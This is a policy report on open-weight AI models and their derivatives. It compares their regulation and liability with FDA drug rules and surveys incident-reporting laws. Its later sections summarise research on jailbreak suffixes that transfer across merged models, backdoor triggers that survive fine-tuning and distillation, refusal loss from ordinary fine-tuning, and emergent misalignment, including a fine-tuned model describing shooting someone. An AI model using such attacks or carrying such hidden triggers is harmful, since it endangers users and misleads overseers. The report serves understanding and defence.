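A developer that is unsure about a model can delay publishing its weights, a step it cannot reverse. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Z.AI took a similar approach in 2026 with GLM-5.3, giving it to vetted security partners before publishing the weights.

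Thinking Machines describes a longer sequence in which a developer could first let a small group use the model on the company's servers, then open that service to the public while watching for misuse, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. This would give people who defend computer systems time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers got the same model.

One possible stage, especially relevant to derivatives, is to let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can then see which modifications people want, test the results and stop the harmful ones. For example, if hundreds of schools fine-tuned the model on lessons and some of the resulting models gave dangerous diet advice, the developer could discover this while it still controlled every copy.

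A staged release would work better against accidental harm than against deliberate misuse. A school has no reason to hide what it is doing, but someone who wants a model for fraud has good reason to wait until the weights are released. The stages also take time, and a developer whose competitors publish immediately may lose users to them.

### Who could insist on the tests

FDA's guidance on metabolites is not legally binding. But if a company ignored a metabolite that made up half the exposure in people, FDA could refuse approval until the company supplied more evidence, and the company would earn nothing from sales in the meantime.

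Some scholars therefore see the approval decision as the main source of the FDA's power. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) examines whether approval regulation would work for AI. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a government licence depends at least partly on the results of required experiments. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, also emphasised control over market entry in its 2024 study of the FDA. On this view, a government that copied only the later part of drug regulation, collecting reports, would leave out the part that makes companies cooperate.

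OpenAI and Thinking Machines each ran their tests voluntarily and decided for themselves whether the results were good enough. UK and US government bodies have acknowledged that restricting the release of the most capable open-weight models is one of the strongest safeguards. But according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), there is no clear procedure for deciding when to restrict a release.

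Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying FDA approval would suit advanced AI, because the product to be licensed is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many different people share in building and using a system. Derivatives make the product harder to define and involve still more people. A regulator could not examine thousands of uploads before anyone used them, but it could require the parent model's developer to test a sample of likely modifications, as FDA expects a sponsor to study a drug's main metabolites.

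A licensing rule in one country would restrict what its developers can publish more than what its residents can use, unless other governments adopted similar rules. The FDA can keep an unapproved drug out of American pharmacies, but anyone in the United States can download a model published abroad.

### Modifications that nobody has thought of

The main weakness of testing before release is that people can change a model in far more ways than the body can change a drug. Researchers can account for nearly all of a drug dose by giving a radioactively labeled version to six volunteers, but no similar study could cover nearly all the future versions of a model.

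Fine-tuning alone involves too many choices to test every combination. Developers must choose the data, the training method, the number of steps and how much each step changes the weights. If there were six such choices with five options each, a complete test would need 15,625 training runs. Casper and colleagues note that a safeguard can survive some attacks and fail against others, and that researchers do not yet know which attacks they can safely leave out.

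Methods for modifying a model also improve after the test, whereas the body's enzymes will act on a drug in ten years much as they do today. Someone who modifies gpt-oss now can use training data, software and AI assistants that did not exist when OpenAI tested it in August 2025. OpenAI's result is therefore best read as a minimum, because it shows how dangerous one skilled team could make the model with the methods of the time, and later teams may be able to make it more dangerous.

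Testing likely modifications matters less if a model's abilities are far below the level that worries the developer, because a moderate improvement would still leave the model short of that level. That margin shrinks as models get better. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High capability level if progress continued. Progress in cybersecurity has been very fast. In 2025, they wrote that leading models were still well below expert hackers. By April 2026, according to Thinking Machines, Anthropic had reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and browsers.

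The tests so far have also focused on deliberate misuse that could cause very severe harm. They would not have caught the school's homework model, whose maker had no interest in weapons or hacking. To find problems like that, a developer could make the changes ordinary users make most often, such as fine-tuning on lessons or medical notes and compressing the model to fit a laptop, and then repeat its usual safety tests on each version. It could choose the changes by looking at what people did to its previous model. This would be closer to the FDA's approach, which starts with the metabolites most common in people.

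A developer can keep running such tests after release, and the results could help it decide whether to publish its next model. They would be less useful for the model already public. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a released model can still move into the red zone, but the developer can no longer suspend its release. Any response then depends on the hubs and on people who can protect the likely targets.

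## The case for holding the modifier responsible, and what the law requires

A developer that cannot withdraw a published model also cannot stop others from altering it. Some researchers, companies and open-source programmers conclude that legal duties should fall mainly on whoever makes or misuses the altered version. Drug law partly supports this view. Companies that copy a medicine have their own legal duties, but pharmacies that mix their own versions have much lighter ones. AI law so far applies mainly to the developers of the largest models and requires almost nothing of the people who modify them.

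### Putting duties where the control is

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that developers of open models would find it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to meet a duty to answer for later use, because they can neither monitor nor recall downloaded copies.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter in favour of open models, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". According to Microsoft, more than 270 companies and organisations signed it, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face. They oppose a ban on open weights and want protections tied to demonstrated harms. Because many of them earn money from open models, their concession is stronger evidence than their support for open weights.

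Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, develops the argument further in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He argues that a fraudster who builds a website with Drupal is responsible for the fraud, but the Drupal project is still responsible for its own decisions, such as how quickly it fixes a security hole and when it tells users. For AI, Buytaert would hold model developers responsible for testing and release, hubs for showing where a file came from, product builders for what the product may do, and users for deliberate misuse.

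Buytaert once wanted an FDA for software but now thinks cars are a better comparison, because a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to approve. Governments set standards for car makers and license drivers, and many US states let victims sue a bar that served a drunk driver. Each rule applies to someone who could have prevented the harm.

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* divides the work similarly. The group, which brings together companies and civil society, names a main actor for each safeguard and often a second one. Model developers filter the training data and test for misuse, while the people who adapt a model and the firms that build applications add safeguards for their particular use.

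In the earlier example of the homework app, the uploader chose the lessons that changed the model's behaviour. The app company chose to offer the model to teenagers, and could have tested it with questions about dieting or filtered its answers. The parent model's developer had no part in either decision.

But the developer chose to publish a model it knew people would alter. Refusal removal is already common, so a developer can hardly call the next case unforeseeable. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. In 2026, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 entered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should excuse Meta from the same testing.

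MacCarthy also rejects the argument that safeguards on open models are pointless because people can remove them. People can remove safeguards from closed models too, if the developer lets customers fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, but concludes instead that restricting open weights would leave much of the fine-tuning problem in place.

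In practice, the modifier may also be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. If only the modifier is liable, an injured person could have a valid claim against someone they will never find. Casper and colleagues add that it is hard even to identify where in the chain anyone could usefully intervene.

### What liability could do to open release

Supporters of modifier responsibility also worry about how developers would respond if courts held them liable for strangers' acts. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, points out that such rules favour closed developers, who can monitor their users and suspend accounts. Open developers would face the same liability without those controls.

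The number of derivatives makes this worse. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models, according to the essay. If 1 in 10,000 of the Qwen derivatives led to a successful claim for $1 million, Alibaba would owe $16 million for software that other people had made. Alibaba could pay that, but a university or a small non-profit probably could not, and might stop publishing models.

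Kapoor and colleagues describe what the public would lose. Hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending confidential records to another company. Researchers can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed ones. Open models also let more people decide what a model should and should not say. Kapoor and colleagues describe the economic benefits as largely undocumented. Several of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models.

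The liability argument is much stronger against automatic liability for everything a derivative does than against a duty to test a model or pass on reports, since a developer can do both without controlling what others do with the model. The AI Frontiers essay itself accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a written explanation of the decision to publish.

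### Counting only the added risk

A model that explains how to pick a lock does little harm if the same instructions are in every library. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the extra risk from open models compared with closed models or with older tools such as web search. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
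2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing emails to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show by themselves that open models had made society less safe, though this did not mean they were wrong.

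Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for automated tools that find weaknesses in software, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software could already produce such images, but a fine-tuned image model can depict a chosen person and takes little skill to use.

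The second case supports holding the modifier responsible. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was no longer feasible to stop the spread of general image models, some of which run on a phone, but they thought authorities could and should crack down on the distribution of models tailored to make these images.

The cybersecurity result is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that they knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for software weaknesses. Open models have since become far more capable. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this open-weight model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier.

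GLM-5.2 could do little that Opus 4.6 could not, so its marginal risk looks small if we compare only what the models can do. The risk looks larger if we also consider that Anthropic can monitor how people use Opus 4.6.

Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave such comparisons more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it would have few ways to intervene afterwards. Buytaert's version, from July 2026, is a test for governments, under which they should block a release only if there is clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached that point, but expected one to.

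Marginal risk is a reasonable guide to whether a government should restrict a model, but a poor guide to who should be held responsible for an injury. The thousandth refusal-removed version of a popular model adds almost nothing to what criminals can already get. If that were a defence, every uploader could use it, even though together they had made such models easy to find. Kapoor and colleagues do not propose low marginal risk as a defence, and they acknowledge that their method cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

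### The US advice to watch and wait

The US Commerce Department considered these arguments in a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it advised the government not to restrict the weights for now.

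NTIA still wanted the government to continuously collect evidence about open models, evaluate it, be ready to act, and keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

The government has done more to follow the advice against restricting open models than the advice to monitor them. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July, the White House published an AI Action Plan in which it praised open models for their "geostrategic value" and presented them as a way to spread American technology (FedScoop, 2025).

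Governments do collect some evidence. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists evaluations of several Chinese open-weight models from 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that one of these models scored well below the newest leading models. CAISI also signed agreements with AI companies in May that allow it to assess models after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These efforts concern parent models and do not monitor the versions that other people make from them.

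In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers of the most advanced models volunteer them for review by federal cybersecurity agencies, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies in early August that open-weight models were exempt, but that the officials were considering including them.

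### Who answers for a generic drug

Drug regulators have long dealt with versions of a drug made by someone other than the original company. The most common are generics, which account for about nine in ten US prescriptions. A generic must contain the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug, in the same strength and form, and deliver it to the body in nearly the same way. Its maker has the same duty as the original company to report adverse events to the FDA.

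Lawsuits are more complicated, because a generic must also carry essentially the same label as the original. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court allowed patients to sue a brand-name company for an inadequate warning, since the company could have strengthened the label on its own. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), two women had developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, for years. The court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue the generic makers over the warning, because federal law did not let those companies change it on their own.

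This left patients worse off if a pharmacist had given them the generic. The FDA proposed in 2013 to let generic makers update their own labels, but withdrew the proposal in 2018. Some patients sued the brand-name company instead, even though they had never taken its product.

Most US courts have rejected such claims. The main exception is *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017). A pregnant woman took generic terbutaline to prevent early labour and later attributed her twins' developmental problems to it. Novartis had sold its rights to the brand-name drug about six years before she took the generic. California's Supreme Court still let the case proceed, because Novartis had controlled the wording of the warning and could foresee that generic makers would copy it. Massachusetts allows a claim only if the brand-name company acted recklessly.

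The California court applied something close to Buytaert's principle, with a result open-model developers would dislike. Novartis did not make the pills, but it controlled the information that came with them. By the same reasoning, the developer of a parent model might be liable for a known flaw that it failed to describe, because people who fine-tune the model rely on its documentation. It would not be liable for a harm that the fine-tuning introduced.

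Generics are an imperfect comparison, though, because the law requires a generic to match the original, while most fine-tunes are made to differ from it.

### Compounding pharmacies and semaglutide

Compounded drugs are closer to derivative models. A compounding pharmacy mixes or alters a medicine for particular patients, for example by leaving out an ingredient the patient is allergic to or turning a tablet into a liquid for a child. FDA does not review these versions for safety or effectiveness before patients take them.

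In 2012, contaminated steroid injections from one Massachusetts compounding company caused an outbreak of fungal infections in which more than 60 people died. Congress responded in 2013 by creating a category called outsourcing facilities, which can make compounded drugs in bulk. They register with FDA, accept its inspections and must report serious, unexpected adverse events. Registration is voluntary, and ordinary state-licensed pharmacies can still compound drugs for individual prescriptions, with no federal requirement to report adverse events to FDA.

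Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss. When demand exceeded supply, the law allowed compounding pharmacies to make what were essentially copies, and online clinics sold them widely. The FDA declared the shortage over in February 2025 and gave compounders until that spring to stop making copies, with some exceptions.

The FDA had received 455 reports of adverse events with compounded semaglutide by the end of February 2025 and 605 by the end of July. It warned that the true number was probably higher, because most of the pharmacies involved were not required to report adverse events. No one knows exactly how many people used the compounded versions, either.

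One problem came from how pharmacies supplied the drug. Novo Nordisk sells it in pens that measure the dose, but many pharmacies supplied it in vials, and patients had to draw the right amount with a syringe. FDA learned of people who had injected 5 to 20 times the intended dose, some of whom needed hospital treatment. In this report's terms, the modification had introduced the harm, and the trials of Ozempic and Wegovy could not have revealed it.

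Novo Nordisk did not make the vials, so it would be odd to blame it for the dosing errors, which supports holding the modifier responsible. But that responsibility is of limited use to a regulator if the modifier doesn't have to report the harm. The 2013 law was meant to address this by requiring more of businesses that compound on a large scale, and a similar rule for AI could depend on how many people use a derivative.

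### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act places its main duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic arithmetic steps. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. This duty still applies if the provider publishes the model's weights.

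A serious incident, as Sidhu and colleagues set out, is one that leads directly or indirectly to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses do not count. Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

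In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers a way to comply. It sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for a disruption of infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. Developers that sign it agree to monitor their models after release, look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research papers, and tell people who modify their models how to report incidents. That last commitment is the closest thing in current AI law to pharmacovigilance for derivatives. Meta, whose Llama models have many derivatives, declined to sign the code in 2025.

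Article 73 covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring, education or medical devices. Providers of these systems must report serious incidents to national authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. Article 72 requires them to monitor the systems in use. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed much of this. Duties for the main list of high-risk uses now begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

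Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use computing power as an indication of such a change. A modifier normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

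Modifiers often cannot know that figure. The guidelines offer substitutes for such cases, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives these as one-third of 10²⁵ FLOPs for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Even above the threshold, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold, according to its *General FAQ*.

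The threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a weak indicator of danger. Someone can remove a model's refusals by editing its weights directly, without further training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes this as a regulatory blind spot, because the modifications that matter most are too small for the rules to cover. Under the guidelines, the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification as significant, though it would first have to find out about it.

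### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

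There are four kinds of critical safety incident. One is death or injury that results from someone stealing a model's weights, or accessing or modifying them without authorisation. The others are harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

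The first kind does not cover most modifications, even harmful ones, because most open-weight licences authorise people to modify the model. It could cover a change that the licence forbids, such as removing safeguards.

SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public. This channel is useful in principle, but it covers only the same narrow set of incidents.

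New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues report that the legislature amended it in 2026 to adopt California's definition of an incident. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a much shorter deadline than California's. Mengesha and colleagues note that both laws cover only a few developers and do not require anyone to publish the reports.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is guidance, so it creates no enforceable reporting duty. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, TC260, the national standards committee behind the framework, recommends that open-source developers and communities work together on clearer rules for disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security obligations. China's binding rules on generative AI, which date from 2023, require a company that offers a generative AI service to the public to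 stop any illegal output it discovers, correct the model and report to the authorities. They do not apply to someone who develops a model without offering it to the public as a service.

### A hobbyist's fine-tune

Suppose that the uploader in the homework example is a hobbyist. The parent is a large open-weight model that uses 100 billion parameters for each piece of text, and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

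- Parent: 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs
- Fine-tune on 10 million tokens of lessons: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

One-third of the parent model's figure is 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 1.7 million times the computing power the hobbyist used. As before, the fine-tuned model's diet advice puts a 14-year-old in hospital.

| Law | Hobbyist | App company | Parent's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No report | None now; from December 2027, only if the app is high-risk | Possibly, if it learns of the case |
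| California's SB 53 | No report | No report | No report |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No report | No report | No report |
| China's 2023 rules | No report | Only if it serves the public in China and the advice is illegal | No report, unless it runs the service |

The parent model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a hospital stay could count as serious harm to health. But the developer may never hear of the case. If it does, it might argue that the fine-tuning caused the harm and that its own model would have answered safely. The Act does not clearly specify how much a developer must report about a version it did not make. Article 73 would probably not cover the app company even after 2027, because the education systems on the high-risk list are mainly ones that grade, admit or monitor students, not ones that help with homework.

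The parent model falls below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs in California and New York. Even if it were larger, its developer would not have to report the case, since one child's illness is far below the level of a catastrophic risk. If the same derivative had helped somebody injure 60 people with a biological weapon, the developer of a parent model above the threshold might have to report it, but the hobbyist still would not.

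The family could still sue. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes them liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. A company is also liable for defects in free software it builds into its product, but someone who shares free software outside any business is not. Under this law, the family would have a claim against the app company but probably not against the hobbyist. A lawsuit might compensate the family, but it would not require the company or the hobbyist to warn others who had downloaded the model.

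## Do fine-tunes inherit the parent model's harms?

If the company behind the homework app learned that its model gave dangerous diet advice, it could warn everyone who had downloaded the same file. People who use other models made from the same parent may also need a warning, depending on whether the harm was inherited from the parent, amplified by fine-tuning or introduced by it. Experimental results differ for these three kinds of harm.

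In most of these experiments, researchers modified small models themselves so they could change one thing at a time. This makes causes easier to identify, but the results may not hold for the models people upload to hubs.

### Weaknesses that come from the parent

The best evidence of inheritance concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models inherit their parent's vulnerability to jailbreaks. Someone with access to only the released parent can therefore find jailbreaks that also work on models fine-tuned from it.

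Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, studied merged models from six parents, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They fine-tuned five models from each parent, one for each of five harmless tasks, such as maths and programming. They then searched for a piece of text that would defeat a merge of three of these models, and tried it on a merge of the other two, which shared only the parent with the first merge. They repeated this for all ten ways of dividing the five models.

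When the researchers made harmful requests in plain words, the merged models answered none. With the added text, the models answered between 61 and 89 per cent, depending on the parent. In further tests of six merging methods and several settings, including two kinds of compression, the rate stayed between 57 and 69 per cent. Existing defences lowered it by at most about 11 percentage points.

The text worked much less well on merges from a different parent, which suggests that the weakness came from the parent. But it also worked much less well on the individual fine-tuned models than on the merges, so merging seems to have amplified the weakness as well as passing it on. If investigators find a jailbreak that works on one merged model, other merges from the same parent are probably vulnerable too, but the parent's ordinary fine-tunes may be less so.

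### Hidden triggers in parents and teachers

A backdoor is stored in a model's weights, so a fine-tune of a backdoored parent starts with the backdoor, and further training may not remove it. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training, and Zhe and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors carried over into merged models. If investigators find a backdoor in a parent, its derivatives are therefore suspect until tested.

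Distillation is different, because the student model need not receive any of its teacher's weights. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2, each into a clean student. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10 and 93 per cent of 300 harmful requests, and the students to less than 6 per cent. For three of the six backdoors, the student gave no more harmful answers with the trigger than without it.

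People who plant backdoors usually choose rare triggers so that nobody sets them off by accident. These triggers also seldom appear in the text that developers use for distillation, so the student model is unlikely to learn them. But when De Muri and colleagues designed backdoors to survive distillation, the triggers worked on up to about 60 per cent of requests to the student models. Students of a teacher without a backdoor usually gave harmful answers about 10 per cent of the time.

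Sumit and colleagues tested what happens when the student's training data does contain the trigger. They used a rare two-letter string that made a model refuse an ordinary request as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous backdoor. They trained some teachers with the string at a random place in the request and others with it at the end. Each student then learned from 3,000 requests, 150 of which contained the string.

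| Model family | String at a random place: teacher | Student | String at the end: teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.3% | 16.1% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Llama | 99.5% | 47.4% | 100.0% | 96.9% |
| Gemma | 99.9% | 79.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% |

The percentages show how often the string made each model refuse. The backdoor nearly always transferred when the string came at the end of the request, but the teacher was not always the reason. Llama and Gemma students trained without a teacher, on the same requests with ready-made answers, picked up this backdoor almost as well, so the 150 examples were enough. The backdoor did not transfer in any family when none of the training requests contained the string.

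Students could also differ from their teachers in where the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of requests refused 44 to 89 per cent of requests that had it in the middle. Their students refused only 10 to 14 per cent of those requests, but 85 to 88 per cent when the trigger was at the end. An inspector who tried the trigger only in the middle might wrongly conclude that the student had barely inherited the behaviour.

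These were small models with one artificial trigger, so the percentages may not apply to other backdoors. But the results do show that tests of the teacher can't replace tests of the student.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless, general-purpose data partly removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model. Many researchers have since found the same effect in other models.

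In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) at Canada's National Research Council measured how much the result varies. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on each of two popular question-and-answer datasets with the safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which determine chance details such as the order of the training examples, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data, making 100 copies. They saved another 50 in a test in which they trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions.

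The researchers gave each copy 440 unsafe instructions and used another model to judge how many the copy carried out. For both models and both datasets, fine-tuning on the original answers substantially increased the share of instructions carried out. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers increased it far less, so the increase seems to come more from the new content than from fine-tuning itself.

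The random seed also made a noticeable difference. In the most extreme case, two Llama copies trained with the same data and settings carried out 73 and 82 per cent of the instructions, a gap of about 40 instructions. A researcher who trained only one copy of each model could easily mistake such a gap for a real difference in safety.

A model can also follow an instruction without producing anything harmful. When Fraser and colleagues asked for insults to use on a relative, the Mistral copy supplied them, while one Llama copy made a bland remark about the economy. The judge counted the Llama copy's reply as compliance.

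The choice of data can matter much more than the seed. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it for three harmless tasks: solving maths problems, writing code, and judging whether film reviews were positive. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards.

| Purpose | Harmless data | Same purpose, with 10% harmful data | Harmless data, with safety examples replayed |
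|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 66.0 | 76.7 | 0.5 |
| Code | 46.4 | 86.9 | 0.5 |
| Film reviews | 6.2 | 78.3 | 0.7 |

When trained on harmless data, the maths model was more than ten times as likely to comply as the film-review model, although both had the same parent and the same number of training examples. Anyone who judged the film-review model by the maths model would have greatly overestimated its risk.

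Adding harmful data made all three models unsafe to a similar degree, so the effect of deliberate tampering was easier to predict than that of innocent fine-tuning. The last column shows that someone fine-tuning a model can avoid most of the damage by replaying a small number of safety examples during training and keeping the model's responses to them close to the original ones.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why harmless fine-tuning can make a model less safe. The study compared how an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's weights changed during harmless fine-tuning with how they change during deliberately harmful training. During harmless fine-tuning, the weights drifted steadily in the same direction as in harmful training. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 at first, but later dropped below 1 even though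 the drift had slowed.

Drift can build up during fine-tuning before it causes a large loss of safety, a little like a metabolite that builds up for days before the patient falls ill. A developer who tests a model early in fine-tuning could see only a small loss of safety and assume that the rest of the training is safe. Wang and colleagues also found that some harmless training examples contribute much more to the drift than others, which may help explain why datasets have such different effects.

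### What happens in models people actually publish

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested public models from Hugging Face with five sets of harmful requests. It compared each model with its developer's official instruction-tuned version and scored safety out of 100.

The eight Llama models lost 4.9 safety points on average. One of them is Meta's own version from before instruction training, which scored 17.5 points lower than the official one. The other seven lost about 3.1 points on average, with six losing some safety and one gaining 6.2 points. The four Qwen models gained 0.7 points on average, but one lost 13.5 points and another gained 18.5.

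The Qwen model whose safety score rose 18.5 points also scored 29.7 points worse on harmless requests, because it refused far more of them. Its safety score may have risen because it became more likely to refuse in general, without getting any better at recognising danger.

The models' stated purposes did not predict the results well. A Llama model with its refusals removed lost only 1.9 points, less than another Llama model fine-tuned to use software tools. A Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful data lost 2.7 points, while one intended for programming lost 13.5.

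This sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is. The researchers also chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. But most of these models didn't show a large loss of safety, as they should have if harmless fine-tuning always caused one. Laboratory results are therefore a good reason to test a derivative, but they don't show how unsafe it will be.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

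Fine-tuning can also create behaviour that was in neither the parent model nor the training data. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then expressed a wish to harm people when asked about other things.

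Their best-known result came from eight questions they picked because the answers were interesting. The model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on these questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) therefore wrote 240 new prompts for *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and tested GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

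One prompt was an unfinished sentence about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. The version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and a Qwen model (235 billion). Three others showed it in only one run. Larger models were generally more susceptible, so testing a small model could miss a problem in a larger one from the same family.

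The misbehaviour usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant sign of wider misalignment at that point. Two people who fine-tuned the same parent on the same data could therefore get very different models if one stopped training earlier.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier studies had suggested that a little good training could quickly reverse the misalignment. Most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and Gong's team controlled for answer length.

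The parent still has some influence over this kind of harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finds three internal locations that separately fine-tuned models have in common. Activity from one model at those locations could partly replace activity from another.

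If a derivative shows emergent misalignment, the people who most need a warning are therefore those who trained the same parent, or a larger model from the same family, on the same or similar data. There is much less reason to warn someone who fine-tuned the parent on unrelated data, such as legal documents.

### Traits that pass between sibling models

Subliminal learning is harder to trace. Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student often acquired the trait when both models started from the same base model or from closely matched ones.

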